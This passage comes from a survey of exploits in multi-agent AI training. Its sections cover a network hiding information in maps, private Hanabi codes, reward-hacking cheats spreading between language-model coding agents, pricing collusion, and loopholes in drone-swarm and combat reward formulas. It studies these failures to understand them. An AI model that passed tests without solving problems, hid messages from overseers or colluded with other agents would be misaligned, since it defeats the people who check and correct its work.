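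The gap then no longer measures what the protagonist still has to learn. If the protagonist raised its score from 1 to 3 under strong resistance, the designer would still earn 7 and could respond by increasing the resistance further. The protagonist would spend its training on hopeless tasks, and the antagonist would learn little from easy ones.

Dennis and colleagues did not establish how the designer told the two robots apart. The robots may have begun to move differently, so that the designer could identify each one from its current posture and speed. The antagonist might also have learned to return to postures that the designer could recognise.

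Only the second explanation requires the antagonist to help. In the first, the designer favours the antagonist unaided. Dharna and colleagues call the case collusion because both agents had an incentive to widen the gap, but they report no measurements of the forces or scores that could show how much the antagonist contributed. A designer that had to choose all the forces in advance and apply the same sequence to both robots could not have favoured either one in this way.

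### A message hidden in a map

Networks can also collude by passing information that people don't notice. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Chu and colleagues with CycleGAN, a method for translating between two kinds of image. The experiment did not use reinforcement learning, but it trained two networks together, one to turn aerial photographs into maps and the other to turn the maps back into photographs. Training favoured realistic maps and reconstructions that matched the original photographs.

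A simple map does not contain enough detail to reconstruct a photograph, so the first network hid the missing detail in the map as a faint pattern, and the second learned to read it. In one case, black dots on a white roof reappeared in the reconstructed photograph even though the map seemed to show plain grey there. The researchers wanted the networks to learn how features such as buildings correspond between photographs and maps, but the hidden pattern let the networks reconstruct the photograph without learning this.

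### Private conventions in Hanabi

Partners in a cooperative game can develop a private code without breaking any rule. Researchers often study this in Hanabi, a card game in which players try to build a stack in each of five colours by playing cards in order from 1 to 5. A perfect score is 25. Players can see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on hints about their cards' colour or number.

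Agents that train together can reach superhuman scores, often by using conventions that only they share. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), a player hints "blue" to make its partner play the first card from the left. This is efficient because the player can specify an exact move with one hint, but a partner from another training run might have learned that "blue" means to throw the card away.

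A simpler example shows why self-play produces such codes. Two robots must choose the same door without communicating. They earn 1 point if they both choose the same white door, and 0.8 if they both choose the red one. There are four white doors, which the software numbers arbitrarily. Robots that train together can settle on any white door, such as number 2, and earn 1 point every time. Robots from separate runs will probably have settled on different numbers.

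| Choice learned in training | Average score with training partner | Average score with a stranger that learned the same kind of choice |
|---|---|---|
| One particular white door | 1 | 0.25 |
| The red door | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The score of 0.25 holds if each run settles on one of the four white doors at random, because robots from two different runs then choose the same door a quarter of the time. Self-play favours a white door because it never tests robots with partners from other runs.

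*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu and colleagues, 2020) proposes a small change to self-play. In each training game, the software randomly relabels things that the rules treat as interchangeable, but only for one partner. If π₁ and π₂ are the partners' policies and φ is a random relabelling, training maximises

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where J is the team's expected score and E averages over the possible relabellings. In the door example, one robot's number 2 may now be the other robot's number 4. A plan to meet at white door number 2 succeeds only a quarter of the time even in training, so the robots learn to choose the red door.

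Colours are interchangeable in Hanabi because all five stacks follow the same rules. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) explains that one player therefore sees the colours randomly reshuffled for each game. One player's "blue" hint may reach the other as "green", so "blue" can't become a code for playing the first card.

Numbers in Hanabi are not interchangeable, because players must put down a 1 before a 2. Agents trained with Other-Play tend to hint the number of a playable card, and the partner often plays it safely without knowing its colour. Separate training runs are more likely to share this convention. Hu and colleagues report that their agents could play successfully with unfamiliar AI partners and with people.

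Other-Play has two limitations. Hu and colleagues supplied the list of interchangeable features themselves, and a designer might miss some in a more complicated task. Other-Play also can't choose between two conventions that aren't mirror images of each other. If there were two red doors of different shapes, each worth 0.8, two robots from separate runs could still choose different ones.

### When is a convention an exploit?

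If two agents will always work together, a private convention is a legitimate solution. The goal of Hanabi is to score points, and the partners earn them. Rejecting their code because outsiders can't understand it would be like rejecting AlphaGo's Move 37 because no human would have played it.

The judgement changes if the designers want agents that can cooperate with strangers. The score with a training partner is then only a proxy for the true goal. The door example meets Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable reward because switching from the red door to a white one raises the proxy from 0.8 to 1 but lowers the score with strangers from 0.8 to 0.25.

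Even then, a private convention differs from what happened in PAIRED and CycleGAN. In PAIRED, the level designer ruined the protagonist's training even though no partner had been replaced. In CycleGAN, the hidden pattern in the map let both networks avoid the intended task from the start. A Hanabi pair does its task well until someone replaces one of the players. Unless the designers had said beforehand that the agents must work with new partners, this seems more like a failure to generalise than an exploit.

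## Do exploits spread between language-model agents that share their work?

The exploits described so far took hold because training rewarded them. Language-model agents can also pick up an exploit without further training, by reading a teammate's work. Groups of these agents now divide tasks among themselves. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, coordinated on a shared forum and reviewed one another's findings.

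Two studies from autumn 2026 measured how exploits spread between agents that write software. In both, the exploit is code that passes an automatic test without solving the problem, so passing the test serves as the reward.

### One accepted cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with preregistered designs and predictions. They involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Each agent received a programming problem, usually with one faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed that test. The instructions forbade every agent from bypassing the tests and told it to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task.

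Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 agents with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

These figures probably overstate the effect of seeing a cheat. If agents cheat more on some problems than on others, those working on such problems are more likely both to see a cheat and to cheat without seeing one. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence that only the team instructions contained, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When lone agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents with an empty record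 and no such sentence, only 4 of 68 did.

A later experiment avoided the first problem by planting the cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One example of cheating was enough to make most agents cheat, even those running on models that rarely cheated otherwise. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

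### Rejected cheats and honest warnings

Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. The share of agents that cheated fell from 96 to 68 percent when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated.

Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted cheat may look like permission, and it also shows agents a method that works. Both seem to matter, because many of the lone agents that read the acceptance sentence cheated even though they had no example to copy. Many agents that saw a rejected cheat also cheated, although the rejection gave them no permission.

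Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. When the record left the cheat unlabelled, a team chat message that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 agents. In a direct comparison, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat was unlabelled, but 82 percent cheated after the same warning when the record had labelled the cheat as accepted. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

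Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. On the first of two problems, cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12 percent when they posted warnings.

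On the second problem, by contrast, the agents did not cheat in any of 3,055 submissions, although these networks also contained a planted cheater. Whether a cheat spreads therefore depends on the problem as well as on the agents.

Agents can also start cheating after seeing honest teammates fail. In a separate experiment, nearly all agents with an empty record followed the rule, but 14 percent cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test. Some of the cheating in the networks may therefore have started without an earlier cheat to copy.

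### Cheats learned in training that pass to other models

Vaid's agents used released models without retraining them. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) first used reinforcement learning to train four small models on difficult programming problems, rewarding them when an automatic grader reported a pass. Synthetic documents used earlier in the models' training had described the grader's known weaknesses, and all four models learned to cheat.

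Two of these models then shared their work with 14 other models that had not had this training. The researchers counted a submission as a cheat only if it contained one of three known tricks, passed the weak grader and failed a stricter one.

The researchers tested three ways for a cheat to spread. In the first, the receiving model saw up to ten pieces of the source model's code that had passed the grader on other problems. In the second, both models solved problems side by side and stored their code and results in a shared memory. In the third, the source model wrote a plan in ordinary language and the receiving model turned it into code, with both revising their work after failures. The table shows results for six receiving models paired with the source model that spread its cheats more effectively.

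| Receiving model | Cheats after seeing ten pieces of code | Cheats with shared memory | Problems with a cheat after receiving plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 16.0% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 11.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | Not tested |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.9% |

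The first two columns give the share of submissions that were cheats. The last column gives the share of problems on which the model submitted at least one cheat in up to 16 attempts, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. That share was at most 1 percent when the plans came from an ordinary model.

One test isn't enough to show that a model is resistant. For example, Llama-3.3-70B copied no cheats from this source's code on its first attempts and very few after a failed attempt, but it often carried out a plan that called for a cheat. Hu and colleagues point out that a low rate can mean that a model couldn't recognise or implement the trick, rather than that it declined to use it.

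### When a copied cheat grows or dies out

Hu and colleagues also arranged models in chains. Each agent saw only code from the previous agent that had passed the weak grader, so after the first step the original source was gone. Suppose a small share x of the passing code consists of cheats, and each agent sees k examples before it writes its own. The chance that one of them is a cheat is about kx. If θ₁ is the probability that the agent cheats after seeing exactly one, it produces a passing cheat with probability kxθ₁. It produces other passing code with probability u₀, its success rate when it sees no cheats. The share of cheats in the code it passes on is therefore about

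R·x, where R = kθ₁ / u₀.

Rare cheats become more common along the chain if R is above 1 and die out if R is below 1. With invented values of five examples and a 10 percent chance of copying, an agent that passes a quarter of its problems has an R of 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. For an agent that passes four-fifths, R is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. Cheats therefore spread more easily on hard problems, because less honest code passes to compete with them.

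For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, the researchers estimated R at 3.4 (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3) when the copied code contained comments justifying the cheat, and below 1 when it didn't. These comments became more common and more persuasive along the chain, though nobody had asked the agents to defend the cheat. Adding enough correct solutions to the shared code reversed the growth in cheating. When correct solutions made up about 69 percent of the candidates, all three test chains had stopped passing on cheats by the third step.

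### Coordinators that favour cheating agents

Cheating can also affect how a team divides its work. Hu and colleagues had a coordinating model choose among four programmers for each problem. One of the four was a model that had learned to cheat. The coordinator could see each programmer's earlier code and how often it had passed the weak grader. Several coordinators chose the cheating model more often than they chose an ordinary version of the same model put in its place. This also happened when they weren't told the programmers' size or cost.

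Even without adopting the cheat themselves, the coordinators sent more work to the agent least likely to do it properly, because they relied on a pass rate that the cheat had inflated. In a team that shares its code, sending that agent more work would also expose the other agents to more cheats.

Combining several agents' work removed most cheats, and nearly all when honest code had also passed the tests. In another test, a model wrote a final solution after seeing four candidates and their test results. When only the cheating candidate had passed, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted a cheat in 23 or 43 percent of cases, depending on the source. When an honest programmer's candidate had also passed, the rate was below 1 percent.

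### Why the two studies rank models differently

Vaid found that OpenAI's models copied cheats readily, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 copied most of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost never did so on its first attempt. The two studies' results don't directly contradict each other, because no model was tested for copying in both. Claude Opus 5 copied much less than Opus 4.7, so a newer Claude model may behave differently.

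Another difference is that Vaid forbade cheating in every prompt, while the other study's prompts for the receiving models did not mention it. A model that follows explicit rules closely but copies its teammates when no rule applies would look safe in Vaid's study and unsafe in the other.

GPT-5.5's low rate of cheating may also depend on whether honest work can succeed. Vaid's agents saw a cheat for the problem they were working on, and no correct solution could pass, whereas in the other study the examples came from different problems and a correct solution could pass. GPT-5.5 became much more likely to cheat after it failed its first attempt and received the error report. With ten examples, it cheated on about 25 percent of the problems it had initially failed, which is closer to how the OpenAI models behaved in Vaid's experiments.

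Neither study establishes how often such spread occurs in practice. Both used only programming tasks, and about 80 percent of Vaid's agents ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and Hu and colleagues deliberately produced their sources using documents and reinforcement learning. When they left out either one, the resulting sources passed on almost no cheats. The best evidence that a first cheat can arise unprompted comes from Vaid's teams with an empty record, but their cheating depended on a sentence about acceptance and on a test that code couldn't pass without cheating.

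### Copying compared with shared weights

Exploits spread differently when agents share one set of network weights, as the hide-and-seek players did. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) explains that sharing weights makes agents with the same observations and actions behave identically. Sharing also pools their experience, which multiplies the training data by the number of agents.

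Suppose 100 agents play together, and each finds a trick by chance about once in 10,000 games. One of them would then find it about once every 100 games. If they share a network, the next update would make the trick slightly more likely for all of them. With separate networks, each agent would have to find it independently, which would take about 10,000 games. As with physics glitches, the trick still has to be rewarded repeatedly before the agents use it regularly.

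*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) shows how strongly a shared network links agents' behaviour, although it did not study exploits. In the simulation, 900 agents repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours, all learning through the same network. The more randomly the agents acted during training, the less they cooperated afterwards. When the researchers split the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, the agents cooperated much less to begin with, but increasing randomness did not reduce their cooperation as steadily.

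A language-model agent that reads a teammate's cheat can still refuse to use it, as Claude Opus 5.5 did. Agents with shared weights don't have that choice, because a training update changes the policy they all act from, and the change remains after the experience that caused it is gone. Copied cheats seem to depend more on what an agent can still read. In Vaid's experiments, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

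Giving each agent its own weights slows the spread but doesn't prevent several agents from finding the same exploit. Hide-and-seek players with separate networks still learned box surfing, though it took them more games. Copies of one language model are especially likely to independently have the same idea. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code.

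## Which exploits need more than one agent?

A cheat can spread through a group even though any member could have found it alone. Some of Vaid's agents cheated on the programming tests when working alone, but far more did after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. A private code in Hanabi, by contrast, requires a partner. If an exploit needs no other learner, a designer can look for it by training one agent alongside simple scripted ones, which takes much less computation than training a whole group.

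### The replacement test

The cases can be sorted by keeping one agent that carries out the exploit and replacing every other learner with a fixed object or a script that follows hand-written rules and never learns. The test is whether the flaw behind the exploit is still there, and whether using it still raises the agent's reward.

If the flaw remains after the other learners are removed and exploiting it still earns reward, a lone agent can use the exploit. If the flaw remains but exploiting it no longer earns reward, a lone agent could carry out the exploit but has no reason to find it. If the flaw disappears along with the other learners, the exploit can't exist without another agent.

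The replacement for the other player should be a script that does that player's job in the simplest way, for example by standing still or running straight at an opponent. A frozen neural network is unsuitable because it keeps every weakness it learned. A script that sealed itself in a fort and locked both ramps would give a lone seeker a reason to surf on boxes, but only by copying what the hiders had learned.

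| Exploit | Placing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining energy from simulator errors | Open to a lone agent | Sims's creatures did it while swimming and jumping alone |
| Farming StarCraft shields | Open to a lone agent | The enemy is already a script, and one unit can shoot the same shield twice |
| Leaving the fight to the game's AI | Open to a lone agent | One unit can leave the area too |
| Cutting drag by wasting energy | Open to a lone agent | A single controller could also put power in through the wall |
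| Running away behind a box | Open to a lone agent | A script that chases the hider is enough |
| Trapping seekers in a corner | Probably open to a lone agent | Scripted food collectors would be as easy to push, but one hider might run out of time |
| Free riding | Open to a lone agent | A scripted teammate can do the work |
| Crashing rivals at noughts and crosses | Open to a lone agent | The flaw was in how ordinary programs stored the board |
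| Cheating on a programming test | Open to a lone agent | Some agents working alone did it |
| Box surfing | Possible alone, but no reason to find it | It pays only against a closed fort with the ramps locked far away |
| Forcing ramps out of the arena | Possible alone, but no reason to find it | It pays only if seekers have learned to climb |
| Launching off a ramp | Possible alone, but no reason to find it | It pays only if there is a barrier worth clearing |
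| Making a runner fall by lying down | Needs another agent | The mistake is in the runner's learned policy |
| Ring attack on KataGo | Needs another agent | The blind spot came from KataGo's training |
| Extortion | Needs another agent | The opponent has to adapt to its own losses |
| Message hidden in a map | Needs another agent | A second network has to learn to read it |
| Private code in Hanabi | Needs another agent | The partner has to learn the same code |
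| Level designer favouring one robot | Undecided | It depends on how the designer told the robots apart |

A lone agent could use every team-reward exploit in this list. This includes free riding, because an agent can rely on a script instead of a teammate, as the StarCraft team did when it left its units to the game's AI.

Splitting a team's goal can still create gaps that a single agent's reward would not have. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) points out that designers usually approximate twice, once when they divide the overall goal into individual goals and again when they train a policy for each one. The division can introduce errors even when the overall goal is perfect. Suppose each search robot in the earlier example earned a point for every room it searched. Robots A and B would both earn a point for room 3, so the team's rewards would add up to 5 although it had covered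 only 4 rooms.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* describes reward hacking as a multi-agent failure, because a cheat learned by one language model can pass to others. That description fits the spread, but a lone agent can also use the cheat, and Vaid's planted examples suggest that an agent can copy it from a stored file alone.

It is unclear whether the exploit in PAIRED needed a second learner. It did if the antagonist helped the level designer recognise each robot. If the designer recognised them unaided, it could have done the same with two scripted robots.

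Some exploits need another agent, but not one that is still learning. The attackers trained against frozen versions of KataGo and the runner. Extortion, by contrast, works only on an opponent that adapts. Against a script that always cooperates, an agent earns 5 points a round by always defecting, compared with about 3.7 by extorting.

Anthropic found a similar dependence in a pricing game. Between three and eight language-model agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. If rivals always charged 15, for example, a seller could take all their customers by charging 14.99. Keeping the price at 15 makes sense only if the others would respond to a price cut by cutting theirs.

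### Box surfing with one hider and one seeker

The hide-and-seek experiment offers the best evidence on exploits that a lone agent has no reason to find. Baker and colleagues varied team size and how much the arena changed between games, then counted how many of the six stages appeared.

| Players on each team | Walls | Boxes | Starting positions | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Random | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | 6 |
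| 1 | Random | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | 6 |
| 1 | Random | 7, fixed shapes | Random | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | None | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | 4 |
| 1 | None | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | 2 |
| 1 | None | 7, fixed shapes | Random | 2 |
| 1 | None | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | 2 |

All six stages emerged with just one hider and one seeker, so box surfing doesn't require teammates. Every version had an opponent, however, so these results can't show directly what happens without one. The reward structure suggests that an opponent is needed, since the seekers were not rewarded for touching boxes, and surfing became worthwhile only because the hiders had closed their fort and locked the ramps.

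Team size did matter when the researchers removed the walls. Larger teams reached four stages, while single players reached only two. Without walls, a lone hider has to build every side of a fort from boxes within 96 steps, and may rarely finish. In two of the three versions that reached only two stages, the hiders ran away instead and used boxes as movable shields. If no hider builds a fort, the seekers have no use for ramps, so the later stages never develop.

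Removing the walls also prevented surfing in the larger teams. The arena therefore affects which exploits appear, even when the simulator's flaw stays the same.

Larger teams were better at the defence against surfing, but three hiders locked far fewer than three times as many boxes as one. One reason may be that the arena never held more than nine boxes, so if one hider could lock most of them, extra hiders had few left to lock.

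### What curious agents did without the game

Baker and colleagues also trained agents without the hide-and-seek reward, paying them for reaching situations they had rarely seen. The reward was

r = 0.1 / √N(S),

where N(S) is the number of times situation S had occurred. A first visit earned 0.1 and a hundredth visit only 0.01.

The results depended on which details the software used to tell situations apart. When it recorded only the boxes' positions, a single agent travelled widely and moved the boxes a lot. When it also recorded their rotation and velocity, the agent travelled less and moved the boxes much less. Movement was also low when one to three agents were rewarded based on everything a hide-and-seek player can observe. With this full description, another method, which rewards an agent for situations that a second network predicts badly, did slightly better.

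This is probably because longer descriptions make almost every situation count as new. The software divided each measurement into 30 ranges, so two coordinates for one box give 30², or 900, combinations. Adding one number for rotation and two for velocity raises the total to 30⁵, or about 24 million, before compression. A small nudge is then almost as likely to produce a new situation as pushing the box across the room.

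Curiosity led agents to handle boxes a lot only when the researchers had chosen the right things to count, while competition did not depend on that choice because opponents made some uses of boxes more rewarding than others.

This doesn't prove that a lone agent would never discover surfing. The researchers measured only how far agents and boxes moved, which wouldn't distinguish surfing from ordinary pushing. Some of the curiosity runs also had no ramps, which agents need to get onto boxes. The researchers changed both the number of agents and the description of the situation, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

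A lone agent can find odd ways of moving if its reward encourages variety. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid whose trials normally ended when its body dropped too low. Its designers removed that rule and searched for as many ways of moving as possible, distinguished by how long each foot touched the ground. They had assumed a walker could not keep both feet off the ground, but the humanoid fell over and pushed itself along with its hips.

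Rewards for novelty can also create exploits. In another account, an agent playing *Pokémon Red* earned reward for seeing new screens. It left its starting room as intended, then stayed in the first town beside animated water and flowers, which kept producing slightly different screens.

### Are other agents just part of the environment?

One could object that to any single learner, the other agents are part of its surroundings, so every multi-agent exploit is also a single-agent exploit. The mathematics supports this. If agent i takes action aᵢ in state s, the chance that the next state is s′ is

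Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s).

P stands for the simulator's rules, a₋ᵢ for the other agents' actions and π₋ᵢ for their policies, and the sum is over all the actions the others might take. As long as their policies stay fixed, Pᵢ describes an ordinary single-agent environment. Gleave and colleagues relied on this when they held the runner's policy fixed and trained a blocker against it.

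Once the others learn, π₋ᵢ changes and Pᵢ changes with it. This affects repairs differently depending on where the flaw is.

In CoastRunners, moving the targets would permanently stop the boat from circling. Box surfing also depends on a constant flaw in the environment. Agents could push themselves along in mid-air from the first game, and learning changed only how useful this was. One repair would have stopped every future seeker from surfing. Designers could prevent exploits like these by repairing every flaw, but they would need to know what the flaws were, and OpenAI wrote of strategies that "we did not know our environment supported".

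A fixed list of repairs cannot cover flaws in the other agents' policies, because each round of training changes those policies. After researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, their next attacker won with rings of stones instead. KataGo then practised against rings but still lost to larger rings and to the gift attack.

The objection is partly right, because the flaws in a simulation can change even without a second agent. Retraining a learned simulator, such as the imitation of Doom, may remove some errors and introduce others. But an opponent that learns is a harder problem, since it is rewarded for doing whatever hurts the other side most.

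The middle group is also open to challenge, because a lone seeker might learn to surf if a designer built a fort, locked two ramps at the edge of the arena and left a loose box nearby. Baker and colleagues did something similar with ramps in one follow-up test, where a single agent had to lock boxes in three rooms without doors and could use ramps to climb between them. They might have thought of the surfing arena too, since they expected ramp defence. But they would have been setting up the problem by hand, whereas the hiders in hide-and-seek created it without being told to.

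### How other classifications divide the cases

Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, starts from a different question. He calls something a multi-agent failure if an agent that can do well in some circumstances harms its own results because of what others do. He lists five kinds:

- **Accidental steering:** several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate.
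- **Coordination failure:** agents clash although their goals are compatible.
- **Adversarial optimisation:** an opponent takes advantage of a gap in the victim's model of the world.
- **Input spoofing and filtering:** an opponent feeds the victim false evidence or hides true evidence.
- **Goal co-option:** an opponent takes control of the system on which the victim runs or relies.

The runner that fell over fits adversarial optimisation. Accidental steering comes closest to the replacement test, because Manheim specifies that the failing agent does not or cannot trigger the failure alone. In one of his models, each agent measures success by its own contribution xᵢ, while the shared goal is worth

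G = a + Σxᵢ if Σxᵢ ≤ T, and G = a − Σxᵢ if Σxᵢ > T.

Suppose a is 20, the threshold T is 10 and each fishing fleet catches 4 tonnes. Two fleets produce a value of 28. A third fleet raises the total catch to 12 and cuts the value to 8, although every fleet still records a good catch.

Anthropic saw something like this when agents managing job queues on a system with limited capacity flooded it with up to 30 automatic requests a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. The replacement test can miss such failures because the other participants don't have to be learning. Manheim mentions two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other and drove a biology book's price to tens of millions of dollars.

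Manheim's list leaves out agents that coordinate to manipulate a system, so it has no obvious place for the message hidden in a map. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, cover this with a classification based on what the agents want and whether the designers want them to cooperate:

| Failure | Agents' goals | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | They fail to cooperate | Hanabi partners with different codes |
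| Conflict | Different, but partly compatible | They fail to cooperate | Extortion |
| Collusion | The same or partly compatible | They cooperate when they should compete or work independently | The message hidden in a map |

Hammond and colleagues tested miscoordination with two language models, one trained to move right for emergency vehicles and the other to move left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each rule works among agents that share it, as private codes do in Hanabi.

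*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports all three failures in Anthropic's experiments. The pricing agents colluded, and agents told to rewrite the same software in different programming languages sabotaged one another. In a third experiment, groups of four agents had to combine facts that were each known to only one member. The groups chose correctly in 17 to 36 percent of cases with most models and in about 85 percent with the best model. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the difficulty was in sharing the facts rather than using them.

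*Institutional AI* (2026) treats miscoordination as an ordinary failure, because the agents don't reach their own goals. It attributes conflict and collusion to agents pursuing their goals successfully, and argues that better communication standards would help mainly with miscoordination. Most exploits resemble collusion in that the agents get the reward they were trained to seek.

Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that could arise "in essentially the same way" with a single AI system. This criterion is close to the replacement test and would exclude shield farming. But their three failures don't cover box surfing either, because hide-and-seek is zero-sum and the teams competed as the designers intended. Manheim's scheme could count surfing as adversarial optimisation, but only as a failure by the hiders. Whether it was also a failure of the seekers' training depends on what the designers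 wanted the seekers to learn.

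## Which exploits would plausibly appear when a drone swarm is trained in simulation?

Several research groups now train drone swarms much as OpenAI trained its hide-and-seek players. Published studies report little outright cheating. But some trained vehicles did things their designers didn't want, and several reward formulas contain gaps that vehicles might learn to exploit with longer training.

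### How researchers train swarms

Most swarm simulators leave out much of the physics of flight. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Scalable Resilience in UAV Swarms*, trained drones to repair a radio network that had split apart after many of them failed. Their drones fly on a flat plane, and the software updates each drone's position by

p(t + Δt) = p(t) + v(t)·Δt,

where v is the velocity that the policy chose and Δt is the length of a step. The model limits a drone's speed but not how quickly its velocity can change, so a drone can reverse direction instantly. The policy learned on swarms of 20 and then controlled simulated swarms of up to 500 without further training.

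Some simulators also simplify collisions. *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (Lourenço and Grilo, 2025) studies four drones that try to stay in contact near a radio jammer. One version allows all collisions, another forbids them, and an intermediate version lets drones overlap in flight as long as they are apart at the end of each planning period.

*Autonomous Drone Combat*, by Hansen, Louette and colleagues, uses a much more detailed physics simulator, in which policies control the thrust and turning forces of small quadcopters. One drone learns to reach a target, while another learns to stop the attacker by colliding with it.

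Other projects use scripted opponents. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026) trained a pair of simulated F-16 fighters against two that followed rules written by experts. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) made the opponents harder in stages. They first hovered in place, then moved at random, then followed a script and finally used earlier versions of the learned policies. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Unmanned Surface Vehicle Hunting Missions*, Leskinen (2026) trained 24 uncrewed boats to find and sink a warship with scripted defences. Designers train these fighters and boats in the same way as drone swarms and face the same choices about rewards, though they aren't drone swarms in the narrow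 sense.

One such choice is whether to reward the team or each member. Leskinen used a single team reward, and Hansen and colleagues rewarded each drone separately. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Collaborative UAV Relay Networks under Jamming Attacks* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) combines team and individual rewards for five drones that relay radio traffic between ground vehicles. *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) uses a team reward for drones that map unknown terrain together.

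### What the reward terms pay for

The last column of this table gives loopholes that the formulas would allow, whether or not any agent has used them.

| Reward term | Loophole it closes | Loophole it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Points for newly mapped cells (Karakasis and Saad) | Flying over known ground again | Trailing a teammate and sharing its reward |
| Constant cost per step (Karakasis and Saad) | Hovering without exploring | Ending the mission early, if a drone can cause that |
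| Penalty for overlapping discoveries (Karakasis and Saad) | Two drones mapping the same cells at once | Flying one step behind a teammate |
| Penalty for flying too close (Karakasis and Saad) | Risky formations | Avoiding narrow areas altogether |
| Bonus for each assigned vehicle (Nguyen and colleagues) | Idling while teammates relay | Collecting assignments but relaying little |
| Penalty of 5 for leaving the map (Selmonaj and colleagues) | Scoring kills and then flying out | Leaving anyway, if other rewards add up to more |
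| One-time bonus for detecting the target (Leskinen) | Exploring for ever without finding the target | Losing contact again after detection |
| Penalty for lost boats, charged at the end (Leskinen) | Avoiding the warship to stay safe | Taking needless risks on the way |

Rewarding only newly mapped cells is strong protection against farming, because drones can't collect a reward twice for the same ground. The constant penalty per step is also fairly safe in this simulator. A mission ends early if any drone's battery runs out, but all the batteries drain at a fixed rate, so a drone can't escape the penalty by draining its battery faster.

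The overlap penalty counts only cells that two drones discover in the same step, so drones can avoid it by arriving at different times. Suppose two drones are each about to see 10 new cells, 4 of which are the same. If they arrive together, they map 16 cells and incur a penalty for 4 overlaps. If one arrives a step later, they still map 16 cells but incur no penalty. A drone that always followed another at a safe distance could map nothing new and never incur the penalty.

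Nguyen and colleagues added the bonus for assigned vehicles "to incentivize participation". The bonus depends on how many vehicles are assigned to a drone, and a separate reward depends on how much data the drone relays. If the software assigned each vehicle to the nearest drone, for example, a drone could get the bonus by hovering over a cluster of vehicles while a jammer blocked their messages. Whether this would be worthwhile depends on how the two rewards are weighted.

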